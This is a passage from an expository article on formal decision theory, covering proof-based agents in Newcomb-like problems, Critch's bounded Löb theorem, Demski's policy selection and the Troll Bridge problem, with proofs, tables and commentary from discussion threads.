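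Some opponents also take too long to show that they would cooperate. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a program WaitFairBot that defects at every world up to K. After that, it cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Take a modal agent that defects against DefectBot at every world from some point on, and let K be larger than that point. Up to world K, WaitFairBot acts the same as DefectBot, so the agent defects against it at world K. PA+K therefore cannot prove that the agent cooperates, and WaitFairBot defects at all later worlds too. An agent that always cooperates gets WaitFairBot's cooperation for every K, but any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not once K is large enough. In a comment on Arbital's article, one researcher concludes that there is probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents, and regards them mainly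 as a way to illustrate basic ideas in decision theory.

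## When agent and predictor differ in axioms or computing time

The agents and predictors of the previous section search infinitely many proofs. Real programs have to stop, and the agent may stop much later than the predictor, or much earlier. In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", extra computing time costs the agent $999,000, even though it ought to help.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed the problem in 2010 as a challenge to UDT. His predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, and does not simulate the agent. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to learn the forecast by running the predictor's code from start to finish, which it does. The forecast is then the same whichever action the agent considers, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed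 box empty, and the agent collects $1,000. A program that just returns "one-box" gets $1 million from the same predictor.

A UDT agent ignores observations when it chooses a policy, so seeing a full box would not lead it to take both. But it does take mathematical facts into account, and the output of the predictor's program is one. Once the agent has computed that output, it no longer treats the prediction as depending on its choice.

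One early objection was that a predictor the agent can simulate is no different from a rock with "two-box" written on it. Nothing the agent does affects the rock, so the agent is right to take both boxes. The reply is that the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's decision theory and would have predicted differently for a different agent. Both points are correct. Given the forecast, this agent could do no better than take both boxes, but another program in its place would have done far better.

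The predictor's accuracy also depends partly on the agent. An agent with much more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite, and then no forecast would be right.

### Slepnev's formal version

In 2011 Slepnev turned the story into a problem about proof search. The agent goes through all proofs up to some length M and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The predictor goes through proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's formal system is consistent. The predictor can then reason as follows:

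1. The agent has time to trace the predictor's whole run, so it proves that the closed box holds some amount X.
2. It therefore proves that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. It would one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
4. In that case its system would have proved two different payoffs for the action it takes. The system could also trace the agent's finite run and prove that the agent takes that action, so it would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out.
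5. So the agent two-boxes.

The predictor can make this argument without knowing X, so it does not need to predict its own forecast. The proof is also short enough for the predictor to find, so it leaves the box empty.

### One lemma, two outcomes

Patrick LaVictoire worked out two cases. In one case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches PA proofs without a limit. In the other, they swap roles.

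| | ZFC agent | PA agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| The predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Action | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Closed box | full | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both results use the same lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a proof of about log N symbols that such a program stops within N steps, then ZFC also has a proof of about log N symbols that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. (Writing down the number N already takes about log N symbols.)

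One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The other holds because the run is finite, so PA can prove the output with a list of every step. One reader noted that the list's length in symbols grows faster than N, since each entry must describe the program's whole memory. But the ZFC proof does not have to contain the list, only to show that every finite run has one.

The ZFC agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor searches PA proofs until it finds one that the agent one-boxes, in which case it fills the box, or one that the agent two-boxes, in which case it leaves the box empty.

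1. The agent always stops, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor is right, and therefore that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.
2. Suppose the agent stopped earlier, at a proof of some better payoff for an action. It would take that action, and ZFC could prove this by tracing the agent's run. ZFC would then prove two different payoffs for the action taken and be inconsistent.
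3. If N is large enough, the agent therefore reaches the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.
4. PA can trace the agent's run too, so it proves that the agent one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

The PA agent searches in the same order, but this time the lemma applies to the predictor, whose search is the one with a limit.

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that it does, by tracing the predictor's run. The agent then proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and two-boxes.
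2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that as well. The agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and two-boxes.
3. ZFC can prove both of these steps briefly. It knows that PA is sound, so it can rule out that a false proof of a higher payoff diverts the agent.
4. The predictor finds this proof that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains the same two outcomes without length limits. The program that reasons in PA also gets every true Π₁ statement as an axiom, which lets the program prove that a search fails whenever one does.

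### Should the PA agent two-box?

The ZFC agent can prove that its predictor's formal system is sound. The PA agent cannot prove even that its predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent, because such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. In Newcomb's story, the agent has good reason to believe the forecast. But as far as the PA agent can prove, ZFC might be inconsistent and the forecast worthless. One can argue that the PA agent is therefore right to two-box, since nobody should give up $1,000 for a worthless forecast.

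The reply concerns what PA proves about one-boxing, the action not taken. PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the only trouble were that the agent cannot verify the predictor, we would expect PA to leave this payoff open. Because PA proves only one of the two figures, the result passes Fallenstein's test, which requires one provable outcome for each action.

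The argument for two-boxing is also wrong about which difference between agent and predictor matters. LaVictoire's cases change the axioms and the computing time together, but one can change them separately. An agent could have axioms strong enough to prove ZFC sound and enough time to trace the predictor's search. If the opaque box were full, this agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and take both boxes. But the predictor fills the box only if ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The box is therefore empty, and the agent gets $1,000 even though it can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound.

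Conversely, take the previous section's predictor, which fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and let the agent search PA proofs only up to a large length N. Its run is finite, so PA has a short proof that if the agent one-boxes, then PA proves it. The agent finds this proof, one-boxes, and gets the million, although it cannot prove PA consistent. Without the length limit, the same agent got nothing. So in these examples it matters more whether the agent can compute the forecast before it chooses than whether it can vouch for the predictor's axioms. (LaVictoire's own predictor stops at whichever proof it meets first, so there the agent does need PA's consistency, to exclude an earlier proof that it two-boxes.)

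### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a predictor that searches only for short proofs of one-boxing, like FairBot with a length limit. The answer was that the agent would still trace the search and two-box. The agent gets the million only if it is also a FairBot, and that is enough when both searches are unlimited. With a limit, each program seems to wait for the other until both run out of proofs to check.

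*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that they cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to guess the outcome, and that all of them at first guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

□ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof could have lines too long for any computer to store. His formal system can be PA with binary notation for numbers and the ability to introduce abbreviations. In binary, the number k takes only about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. He also needs a function E such that, if φ has a proof of at most k characters, the system can prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters.

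Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c. Critch's theorem states that if the system proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for all k. The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of the characters:

1. Choose g(k) so that it grows faster than lg k while E(g(k)) still grows more slowly than f(k). Choose h(k) to grow faster than E(g(k)) and more slowly than f(k).
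2. By a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable, there is a formula ψ such that the system proves, for every k, that ψ(k) is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).
3. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can then prove this fact in at most h(k) characters, for large k. Chaining both proofs with step 2 gives a proof of p(k) whose length is g(k) + h(k) plus some multiple of lg k. For large k this is less than f(k).
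4. By assumption, p(k) follows. So for all large k, □_g(k) ψ(k) implies p(k), which by step 2 means that ψ(k) holds.
5. Steps 1 to 4 form a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters. So ψ(k) has a proof of fewer than g(k) characters once k is large, and step 4 gives p(k).

The theorem needs a family of statements because step 5 compares the length of a proof, which is nearly constant, with a limit that grows, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a single fixed limit.

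For FairBot, let p(k) state that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy. If a proof of p(k) with at most k characters exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. E determines how demanding the growth condition is. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for practical theorem provers, based on how compactly one can encode proofs and how fast a program can check each line, but he does not prove this for any particular prover. If he is right, f only has to outgrow lg k, which f(k) = k does.

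A second theorem allows the programs to have different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does, and each raises its limit according to the length of the other's code. If E is linear, the extra allowance only has to grow slightly faster than that length. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes when it finds a proof that the box is full therefore gets the million from a predictor that fills the box when it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, even if different people wrote the two programs.

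Critch uses the result to argue against causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. If one printed D for "defect", the other's answer would not change, so a causal analysis counts D as an improvement. But FairBot is unexploitable, so one FairBot can't defect while the other cooperates.

### What this means for real programs

The proof shows that a threshold exists but does not estimate it, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the length limit. Someone who runs FairBot with a limit of a few hundred characters should expect it to defect against its copy. Recent work often assumes no length limit anyway. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for example, derives FairBot's cooperation from the ordinary form of Löb's theorem. Simulation can replace proof in some cases. *Math for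 AI safety* (2026) describes programs that usually run their opponent's code and copy the result. With some small probability they act without simulating, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) made the theory of length-limited agents precise enough for a computer to check. They specified a formal system, PA with two added symbols for the actions, and proved their results in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but this does not affect the reliability of the theorems because Lean checks each proof. The agents' searches are finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what each program would do instead of running it.

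One of their theorems settles an open problem about CupodBot, a predictor with the opposite default: it cooperates unless it finds a short proof that its opponent defects. When FairBot plays against CupodBot with the same proof-length limit, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit. As an agent in Newcomb's problem, FairBot would get $1,001,000. The argument needs a formal system that treats the two action symbols alike, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to do so.

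Failed searches are harder to analyze than successful ones, because a proof that the search finds also shows that it succeeded, while a proof that a search with limit k failed exists but may need more than k characters. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search fails, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate and the proved statement false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does.

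The extra length such proofs need is connected to an open question about consistency. For each number n, the system can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about n characters suffice. Some outcomes depend on the answer, including one of their examples, in which a program cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. FairBot cooperates with this program only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the program's check for CupodBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues leave the result undecided and compute their further results under both assumptions.

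They compare this with PrudentBot, which needs PA+1 to prove that certain searches fail. An agent with a limit on proof length needs a longer search instead of stronger axioms. This helps explain why a much higher limit hurts the agent in Slepnev's problem. An agent with about the same limit as the predictor may be unable to prove that the box is empty, while an agent with a much higher limit can prove it by tracing the predictor's failed search.

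Drescher's predictor has only a general understanding of the agent, and Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that takes whatever action the player chooses but looks the same to its opponent. If both players can do this, programs can achieve only the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. By the same reasoning, a predictor with partial information can reward one-boxing only if it could detect an agent's switch to two-boxing.

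### Choosing a policy early

Slepnev said that his formal agents had no concept of "stop thinking". A reader proposed letting proofs refer to their own length, so that the agent could prove that any long line of reasoning leads to $1,000 and prefer a shorter one that leads to $1 million. Another participant replied that finding the long proof does no harm if the agent can ignore it, but that existing decision theories have no rule for ignoring a proof.

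Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) supplies such a rule. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and takes the action the policy returns.

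Suppose the predictor has more computing time than the agent's early stage but less than its late stage, and fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of, say, at least 95 percent. The late stage can compute the forecast exactly, but the early stage cannot. The early stage therefore still treats the forecast as depending on the policy, and expects a higher payoff from a policy that reliably one-boxes. The predictor has time to reproduce the early stage, sees which policy it chose, and fills the box. The agent later learns that the box is full, but still one-boxes because it follows the policy. Stronger axioms have no separate effect in this version, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

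The method depends on when the early stage ends. If it ends too soon, the inductor's beliefs are still close to arbitrary and the agent may commit to a foolish policy. If it ends too late, the agent already knows the forecast and two-boxes. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principle for choosing when to end the early stage. An early stage that lags further behind the late one covers more problems of this kind, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies.

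Some problems may have no good moment to select a policy. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. This has the same structure as Drescher's problem, with the agent's existence in place of the million. Policy selection works if the agent selects its policy before it knows whether it exists. But an agent might well start with axioms about itself or with sense data, and these imply that it exists, so even before computing anything it would know too much for policy selection to work.

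Richard Ngo asked in a comment under Demski's post whether an earlier stage could choose the stopping point. The agent could then choose when to stop based on the problem, but someone would still have to decide how long the earlier stage should run. Policy selection also commits the agent to its choice. The chosen policy may be clever enough to consider what other policies would do and imitate them, but this is not guaranteed. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choice, and he did not expect this method to produce one.

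## The Troll Bridge: when the reward depends on the agent's own consistency

In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends on the agent's action and on whether the formal system it reasons in is consistent. Unlike the problems in the last two sections, Troll Bridge involves no forecast of what the agent will do.

Sam Eisenstat found the example while testing a proposed account of counterpossibles, and Abram Demski wrote it up in 2019 in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can cross a bridge, or it can stay off the bridge and go through the stream, which is a worse route. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", for example because its logic is unsound. The formal version replaces the dumb reason with the inconsistency of PA:

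```
U:
  if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
  if A() = cross and PA is consistent, return +10
  otherwise return 0
```

PA is consistent, so a program that just returns "cross" gets +10.

Eisenstat's version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has no troll and different payoffs, but subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the numbers above. A proof-based agent that reasons in PA takes the safe action in Eisenstat's version, so it also stays off the bridge in the troll version. The troll story draws attention to the agent's reason for staying off.

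### The proof that crossing is fatal

The agent runs the usual loop from the best payoff to the worst, and at each payoff it tests crossing before staying. PA proves that staying gives a payoff of 0, so the loop always stops before it reaches −10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
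3. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays +10 or a proof that crossing pays 0. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then proves every conditional that begins "if the agent crosses", including the first one the agent tests, that crossing pays +10. The agent finds this proof and crosses. PA can confirm that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
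5. By steps 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then crossing leads to −10, which is what B states. PA has proved □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, the agent therefore stays. It would cross only if it found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0, and that proof, together with B, would make PA inconsistent. Instead, the agent finds the proof that staying gives 0.

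The version in *Troll Bridge* makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. One cannot infer A → B from A → (□B → B). If A is □B → B, the premise is trivial, and the inference would yield (□B → B) → B. If B is ⊥, that formula is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent. Supposing provability first, as above, avoids the problem.

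The proof can use both suppositions, even though a consistent PA could not satisfy them together, because it concludes only what would follow from them. Since PA proves □B → B, Löb's theorem implies that PA also proves B. The proof also needs the troll's rule, which links PA's inconsistency to a payoff of −10. If we replace "it gets −10" in B with "1 = 2", steps 1 to 4 still show that PA proves 1 = 2, but they do not show that 1 = 2, so step 6 fails.

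The shorter proof from Eisenstat's version also works here. If the agent crosses, it has proved its own logic consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, its logic is therefore inconsistent, so the bridge blows up.

### What happens at each world

The linear model confirms the result:

| Agent reasoning in PA | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | false | true | true |
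| Conditional it acts on | crossing pays +10 | staying pays +10 | staying pays 0 |
| Action | crosses | stays | stays |
| Payoff | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: if it crosses, it gets −10 | true | true | true |

The agent crosses only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. At every other world, B is true because the agent does not cross. Since B holds at every world, PA proves it. "The agent crosses" and "PA is inconsistent" also have the same truth value at every world, so PA proves that they are equivalent.

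The argument depends on what the agent does at world 0, and therefore on the details of its code. One reader objected that it fails if the agent has a different default action. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, because nobody could say in advance which default is right. He added that if the agent crosses by default, the troll can adapt by also blowing up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its default step, though he had not checked the proof for this variant in detail.

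The order in which the agent tests actions also matters. An agent that tests staying before crossing at each payoff stays at world 0. Because it did not cross there, the conditional "crossing pays +10" is provable at world 1. The agent therefore crosses at world 1, and it gets +10 because PA is consistent at that world. The same conditional remains provable at every later world, so this agent crosses safely. In the comments, Demski sketched an argument that was meant to work for any search order. For this agent, however, the argument shows only that PA proves its own inconsistency, and the troll requires that PA actually be inconsistent.

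The troll can adapt here as well, by blowing up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent. The explosion then also occurs at world 1, where this agent first crosses. From world 2 on, the agent stays, and PA proves that crossing yields −10. Changing the search order therefore gets the agent across only one version of the bridge.

### Stronger axioms and stronger trolls

Extra axioms have a similar effect. Say that a bridge depends on PA+n if the troll blows it up exactly when PA+n is inconsistent, and let PA+0 be PA. For agents that test crossing first, the results are

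| The agent reasons in | Bridge depends on PA | Bridge depends on PA+1 | Bridge depends on PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | stays, 0 | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| PA+1 | crosses, +10 | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| PA+2 | crosses, +10 | crosses, +10 | stays, 0 |
| PA+3 | crosses, +10 | crosses, +10 | crosses, +10 |

In general, an agent that reasons in PA+k crosses a bridge that depends on PA+n if and only if k is greater than n. PA+k is inconsistent at worlds 0 to k, so the agent finds a proof of everything there and crosses. At later worlds it disregards everything below world k, so whether it can prove that crossing yields +10 depends first on the reward for crossing at world k. The bridge blows up at worlds 0 to n, so crossing at world k yields +10 only if k is greater than n.

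- If k is greater than n, crossing pays +10 at world k. The agent can then prove this payoff at world k+1, so it crosses again and gets +10 again. The same happens at every later world.
- If k is n or less, crossing pays −10 at world k. The agent can no longer prove that crossing pays +10, and it stays at every later world.

The Löbian proof fails when the agent's axioms are stronger than the system the troll checks. Suppose the agent reasons in PA+1 but the troll checks only PA. If PA+1 proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway, then PA+1 is inconsistent, by the same steps as before. But PA can still be consistent, as at world 1, so it does not follow that the reward is −10.

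All the added axioms are true (assuming PA is sound), and none follows from PA and the axioms before it. Each one lets the agent use a bridge it previously avoided. The optimality theorem for extensional problems guarantees that, for any fixed bridge, there are enough axioms for the agent to use it.

In the story, however, the troll punishes faults in the agent's own logic. If the troll checks whichever system the agent uses, n always equals k and the agent always stays. Adding all the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ at once does not help, because the Löbian proof works for any extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise, provided that the agent and the troll use the same extension.

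A more direct attempt would give the agent an axiom stating that its own system, including this axiom, is consistent. The diagonal lemma allows such an axiom, but the resulting system proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The agent would prove that crossing yields +10, cross, and be blown up.

Unlike the agent, a designer who trusts PA+k can see that a bridge that depends on PA+k's consistency is safe. But if the designer gives the agent that consistency as an axiom, the agent then reasons in PA+(k+1), and a troll that checks the agent's own system will check PA+(k+1) instead.

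### A defensible action for a strange reason

Demski criticizes how the proof-based agent reasons about crossing, but not its decision to stay. The agent acts only on what it can prove, and proving that the bridge is safe would amount to proving that PA is consistent, so it makes sense that the agent does not cross. Even if it could prove nothing about crossing, it would still prove that staying yields 0, and it would stay.

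A program that just crosses gets 10 more, as does an agent that reasons in PA+1, but their higher rewards don't show that an agent restricted to proofs in PA should have crossed. The program never considers whether the bridge is safe, and the PA+1 agent has an axiom that settles that question.

Demski finds the agent's certainty crazy. The agent should arguably be unsure what would happen if it crossed, since it cannot tell whether its logic is consistent, yet it proves that the bridge would blow up. Eisenstat makes the same point about his version. He allows that one might want to assign some probability to each outcome of the risky action, but finds it surprising that an account of counterpossibles would assign certainty to the less plausible one.

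Fallenstein's test for misleading conditionals does not detect the problem, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action: −10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

### Does the agent act as if it controlled arithmetic?

Demski also objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Crossing implies that PA is inconsistent, and the agent avoids crossing because of the consequences of that inconsistency. But PA is consistent or inconsistent whatever the agent does.

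One reader asked what "control" means here, giving the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise. The reader asked whether the man, by deciding whether to jump, decides whether he is insane. Demski answered that he was not claiming that the agent has any view about what it controls. The agent behaves as if it controlled PA's consistency, because it chooses its action according to what the action implies about PA. Causal decision theorists say in the same sense that evidential decision theory treats correlation as causation, although its defenders would not describe it that way.

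Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent, the commenter said, should consider only what crossing would cause when it decides whether to cross. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he had been trying to describe.

A third commenter argued that the agent makes no mistake. The agent's belief about itself is a theorem, and an agent with its code really would cross only if PA were inconsistent. It is looking for a certainty about its own logic that it cannot have, through no fault of its own. The commenter added that, in the agent's sense, anything can control PA's consistency. If a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, and someone reasoning in PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent.

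Demski replied that this confuses two kinds of consistency. For any statement A, PA proves that A and not-A are not both true, so an agent that reasons in PA rules out such a ball. But PA cannot prove that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, which is the statement the troll's rule uses.

Demski objected that the agent's reasoning seems circular, since it expects an explosion only because it expects one, and that such reasoning leads to poor results. The second objection has little force against the proof-based agent if, as he accepts, that agent is right not to cross. His case against this agent therefore depends on whether its reasoning is circular, since he did not find it absurd in itself that an agent might control PA's consistency by doing something that PA proves it will not do.

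When the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent in advance, the proof-based agent gets the million because it infers the forecast from its own action. Forbidding all inferences from an action to the facts behind it would therefore be too simple. The forecast depends on what the agent's program returns, while the consistency of PA does not. But a proof-based agent cannot use this difference, because it checks only whether PA proves a conditional.

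One commenter proposed a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. The agent could reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. This seems sensible, although it also infers a fact about the bridge from the agent's action. The reply was that the agent does not need this inference. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, without reference to the agent's action.

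### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the agent's reasoning to the Smoking Lesion, an older problem for evidential decision theory. In this problem, a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Most people think someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, since it does no harm. Evidential decision theory appears to advise against it, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion.

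| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | the lesion | inconsistent logic |
| Action it makes likely | smoking | crossing |
| Harm it causes | cancer | explosion |
| Conclusion | do not smoke | do not cross |

In both problems, the agent avoids a harmless action because taking it would be a sign of the fault. According to *Troll Bridge*, the proof-based agent does this because it treats its own action as an observation. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and then infers what the world would be like, which is also how evidential decision theory evaluates an action. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up.

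Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the original problem with the tickle defence, which Casper (2020) describes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. If the lesion influences people by giving them an urge to smoke, an agent can notice whether it has the urge before it decides. It can then judge from the urge how likely it is to have the lesion, and the decision adds no evidence, so the agent can smoke. Casper notes that the defence can fail if the agent cannot observe itself well enough, or if it regards itself as one of a group of agents that decide in a similar way. It also fails if the correlation between the action and the fault is perfect.

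In the Troll Bridge, the correlation is perfect, because PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. The agent also has nothing like an urge that it could notice before acting. It would instead have to learn whether PA is consistent, which it cannot prove. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against similar criticism, but he says his defences do not work here.

The analogy with the Smoking Lesion is imperfect in that the Troll Bridge's link between crossing and inconsistency comes from the agent's own decision rule, while the link between the lesion and smoking comes from biology and exists before the agent starts to deliberate. An agent that tests staying first would stay at world 0, and PA would not prove that its crossing is a sign of inconsistency. The usual story about smoking doesn't have the circularity that Demski complains of.

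### The chess player who distrusts a good move

Demski used a chess example to show what is wrong with this kind of circular reasoning. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she also believes that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that poor players would bungle the rest of the sequence. She concludes that if she makes the move, she will make a mistake later, so she rejects it. According to Demski, this is backwards, and the player should work out what the move leads to before judging whether a poor player would make it.

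The reader he was arguing with defended the player. If she has evidence but no proof that the sacrifice works, a rule of thumb against sacrificing the queen is reasonable. Her skill may also vary from day to day. If she has just made several poor moves, she should expect more of them and avoid plans that require precise play. The reader saw no reason she shouldn't account for this in advance and be careful with moves that look especially attractive when she is playing badly.

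Demski conceded that it makes sense to expect further bad moves after a move that looks bad, and said this was not the mistake he had in mind. He also conceded that the agent's reasoning at the bridge makes sense if it is as similar to this as he had suggested. But he maintained that the inference is wrong when it is the only reason the move looks bad. In that case the player thinks the move is bad because she would play badly afterwards, and thinks she would play badly afterwards because the move is bad. He admitted he had no natural example of someone reasoning like this.

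That left open which kind of player the proof-based agent resembles, and Demski said he could imagine deciding that it resembles the sensible one. The agent never takes risks and cannot know that the bridge is safe, so even without already believing that crossing is bad, it has a reason to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong.

The shorter proof supports this concession. The Löbian proof starts from the assumption that PA proves crossing is bad, which makes it look circular. The shorter proof assumes only that the agent crosses, and uses the second incompleteness theorem, which is itself a case of Löb's theorem but does not mention the bridge. The charge of circularity is therefore weak against an agent that acts only on proofs. Demski thinks it is much stronger against an agent that can weigh probabilities, since that agent could cross as a calculated risk.

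### Is the troll unfair?

Some defenders of proof-based decision theory told Demski that the problem is unfair. They think the agent is perfectly reasonable to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent, so the troll punishes the agent for reasoning that is not bad. Demski thinks that whether the Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is reasonable.

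The charge does not fit the formal problem as first stated, in which the payoffs depend only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. The phrase "for a dumb reason" is part of the story and does not affect the payoffs. Every program that crosses gets the same payoff, whatever its reasons, so the problem is extensional. It also meets Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that the outcome depend only on the agent's behavior.

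The charge is stronger against trolls that adapt to the agent. A troll that blows up the bridge when the agent reaches its default step, or one that checks whichever formal system the agent uses, treats two agents differently even though both cross. These versions need an account of what makes a reason dumb, and authors give different ones. Casper's troll, for example, blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that it can expect to gain by crossing.

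One commenter looked for a general definition of a dumb reason to cross. Under one candidate, a reason is dumb if crossing provably leads to a bad outcome although the agent expects a good one. The commenter argued that a Löbian proof then shows that almost any agent would be blown up if it crossed, even one that does not evaluate its actions by what it can prove. The only exception was an agent that expected staying to be worse than an explosion.

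Demski replied that this definition begs the question, because it assumes that an agent should judge an action by what is provable about it, which a critic of proof-based decision theory denies. He thinks the troll should define a dumb reason by a standard that defenders of the theory under test would accept, rather than apply one definition to all agents. For someone who thinks actions should be evaluated by proofs, a proof of a contradiction in PA is a natural example of faulty reasoning.

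Demski does not expect agents to meet such trolls often, and he allows that the problem may be too hard. He values the problem as a simple test of what a theory implies about actions an agent does not take. His examples all involve some version of the chicken rule, but he does not think an agent can just drop that rule, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than trolls.

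## Agents that assign probabilities to unproved statements

Unlike the proof-based agent, an agent with probabilities can cross the bridge as a calculated risk. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that PA is consistent. With payoffs of +10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying, crossing seems to be worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

If the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001, the sum is 9.89999999, and crossing looks worthwhile to any agent that assigns PA's consistency a probability above about one in ten million. One reader of *Troll Bridge* expected a sensible agent to cross for this reason, and added that surviving would give the agent outside confirmation of its own consistency.

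Demski answered with a proof that a natural kind of expected-utility agent refuses to cross, however small the loss.

### The proof for an expected-utility agent

Write P(φ) for the probability the agent gives to φ. The agent is

```
A:
  1. if P(A() = cross) = 0, cross
  2. if P(A() = stay) = 0, stay
  3. otherwise compare the expected payoff given crossing
     with the expected payoff given staying,
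     take the action with the higher one, and stay if they are equal
```

Rule 1 is a chicken rule for probabilities. It applies when calculating the expected payoff "given crossing" would mean dividing by zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

Let B again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses. It crosses under rule 1 or rule 3.
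2. Under rule 3, the agent would expect −10 from crossing, because its probabilities respect the proof of B. It would expect 0 from staying, so it would stay.
3. The agent therefore crosses under rule 1. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
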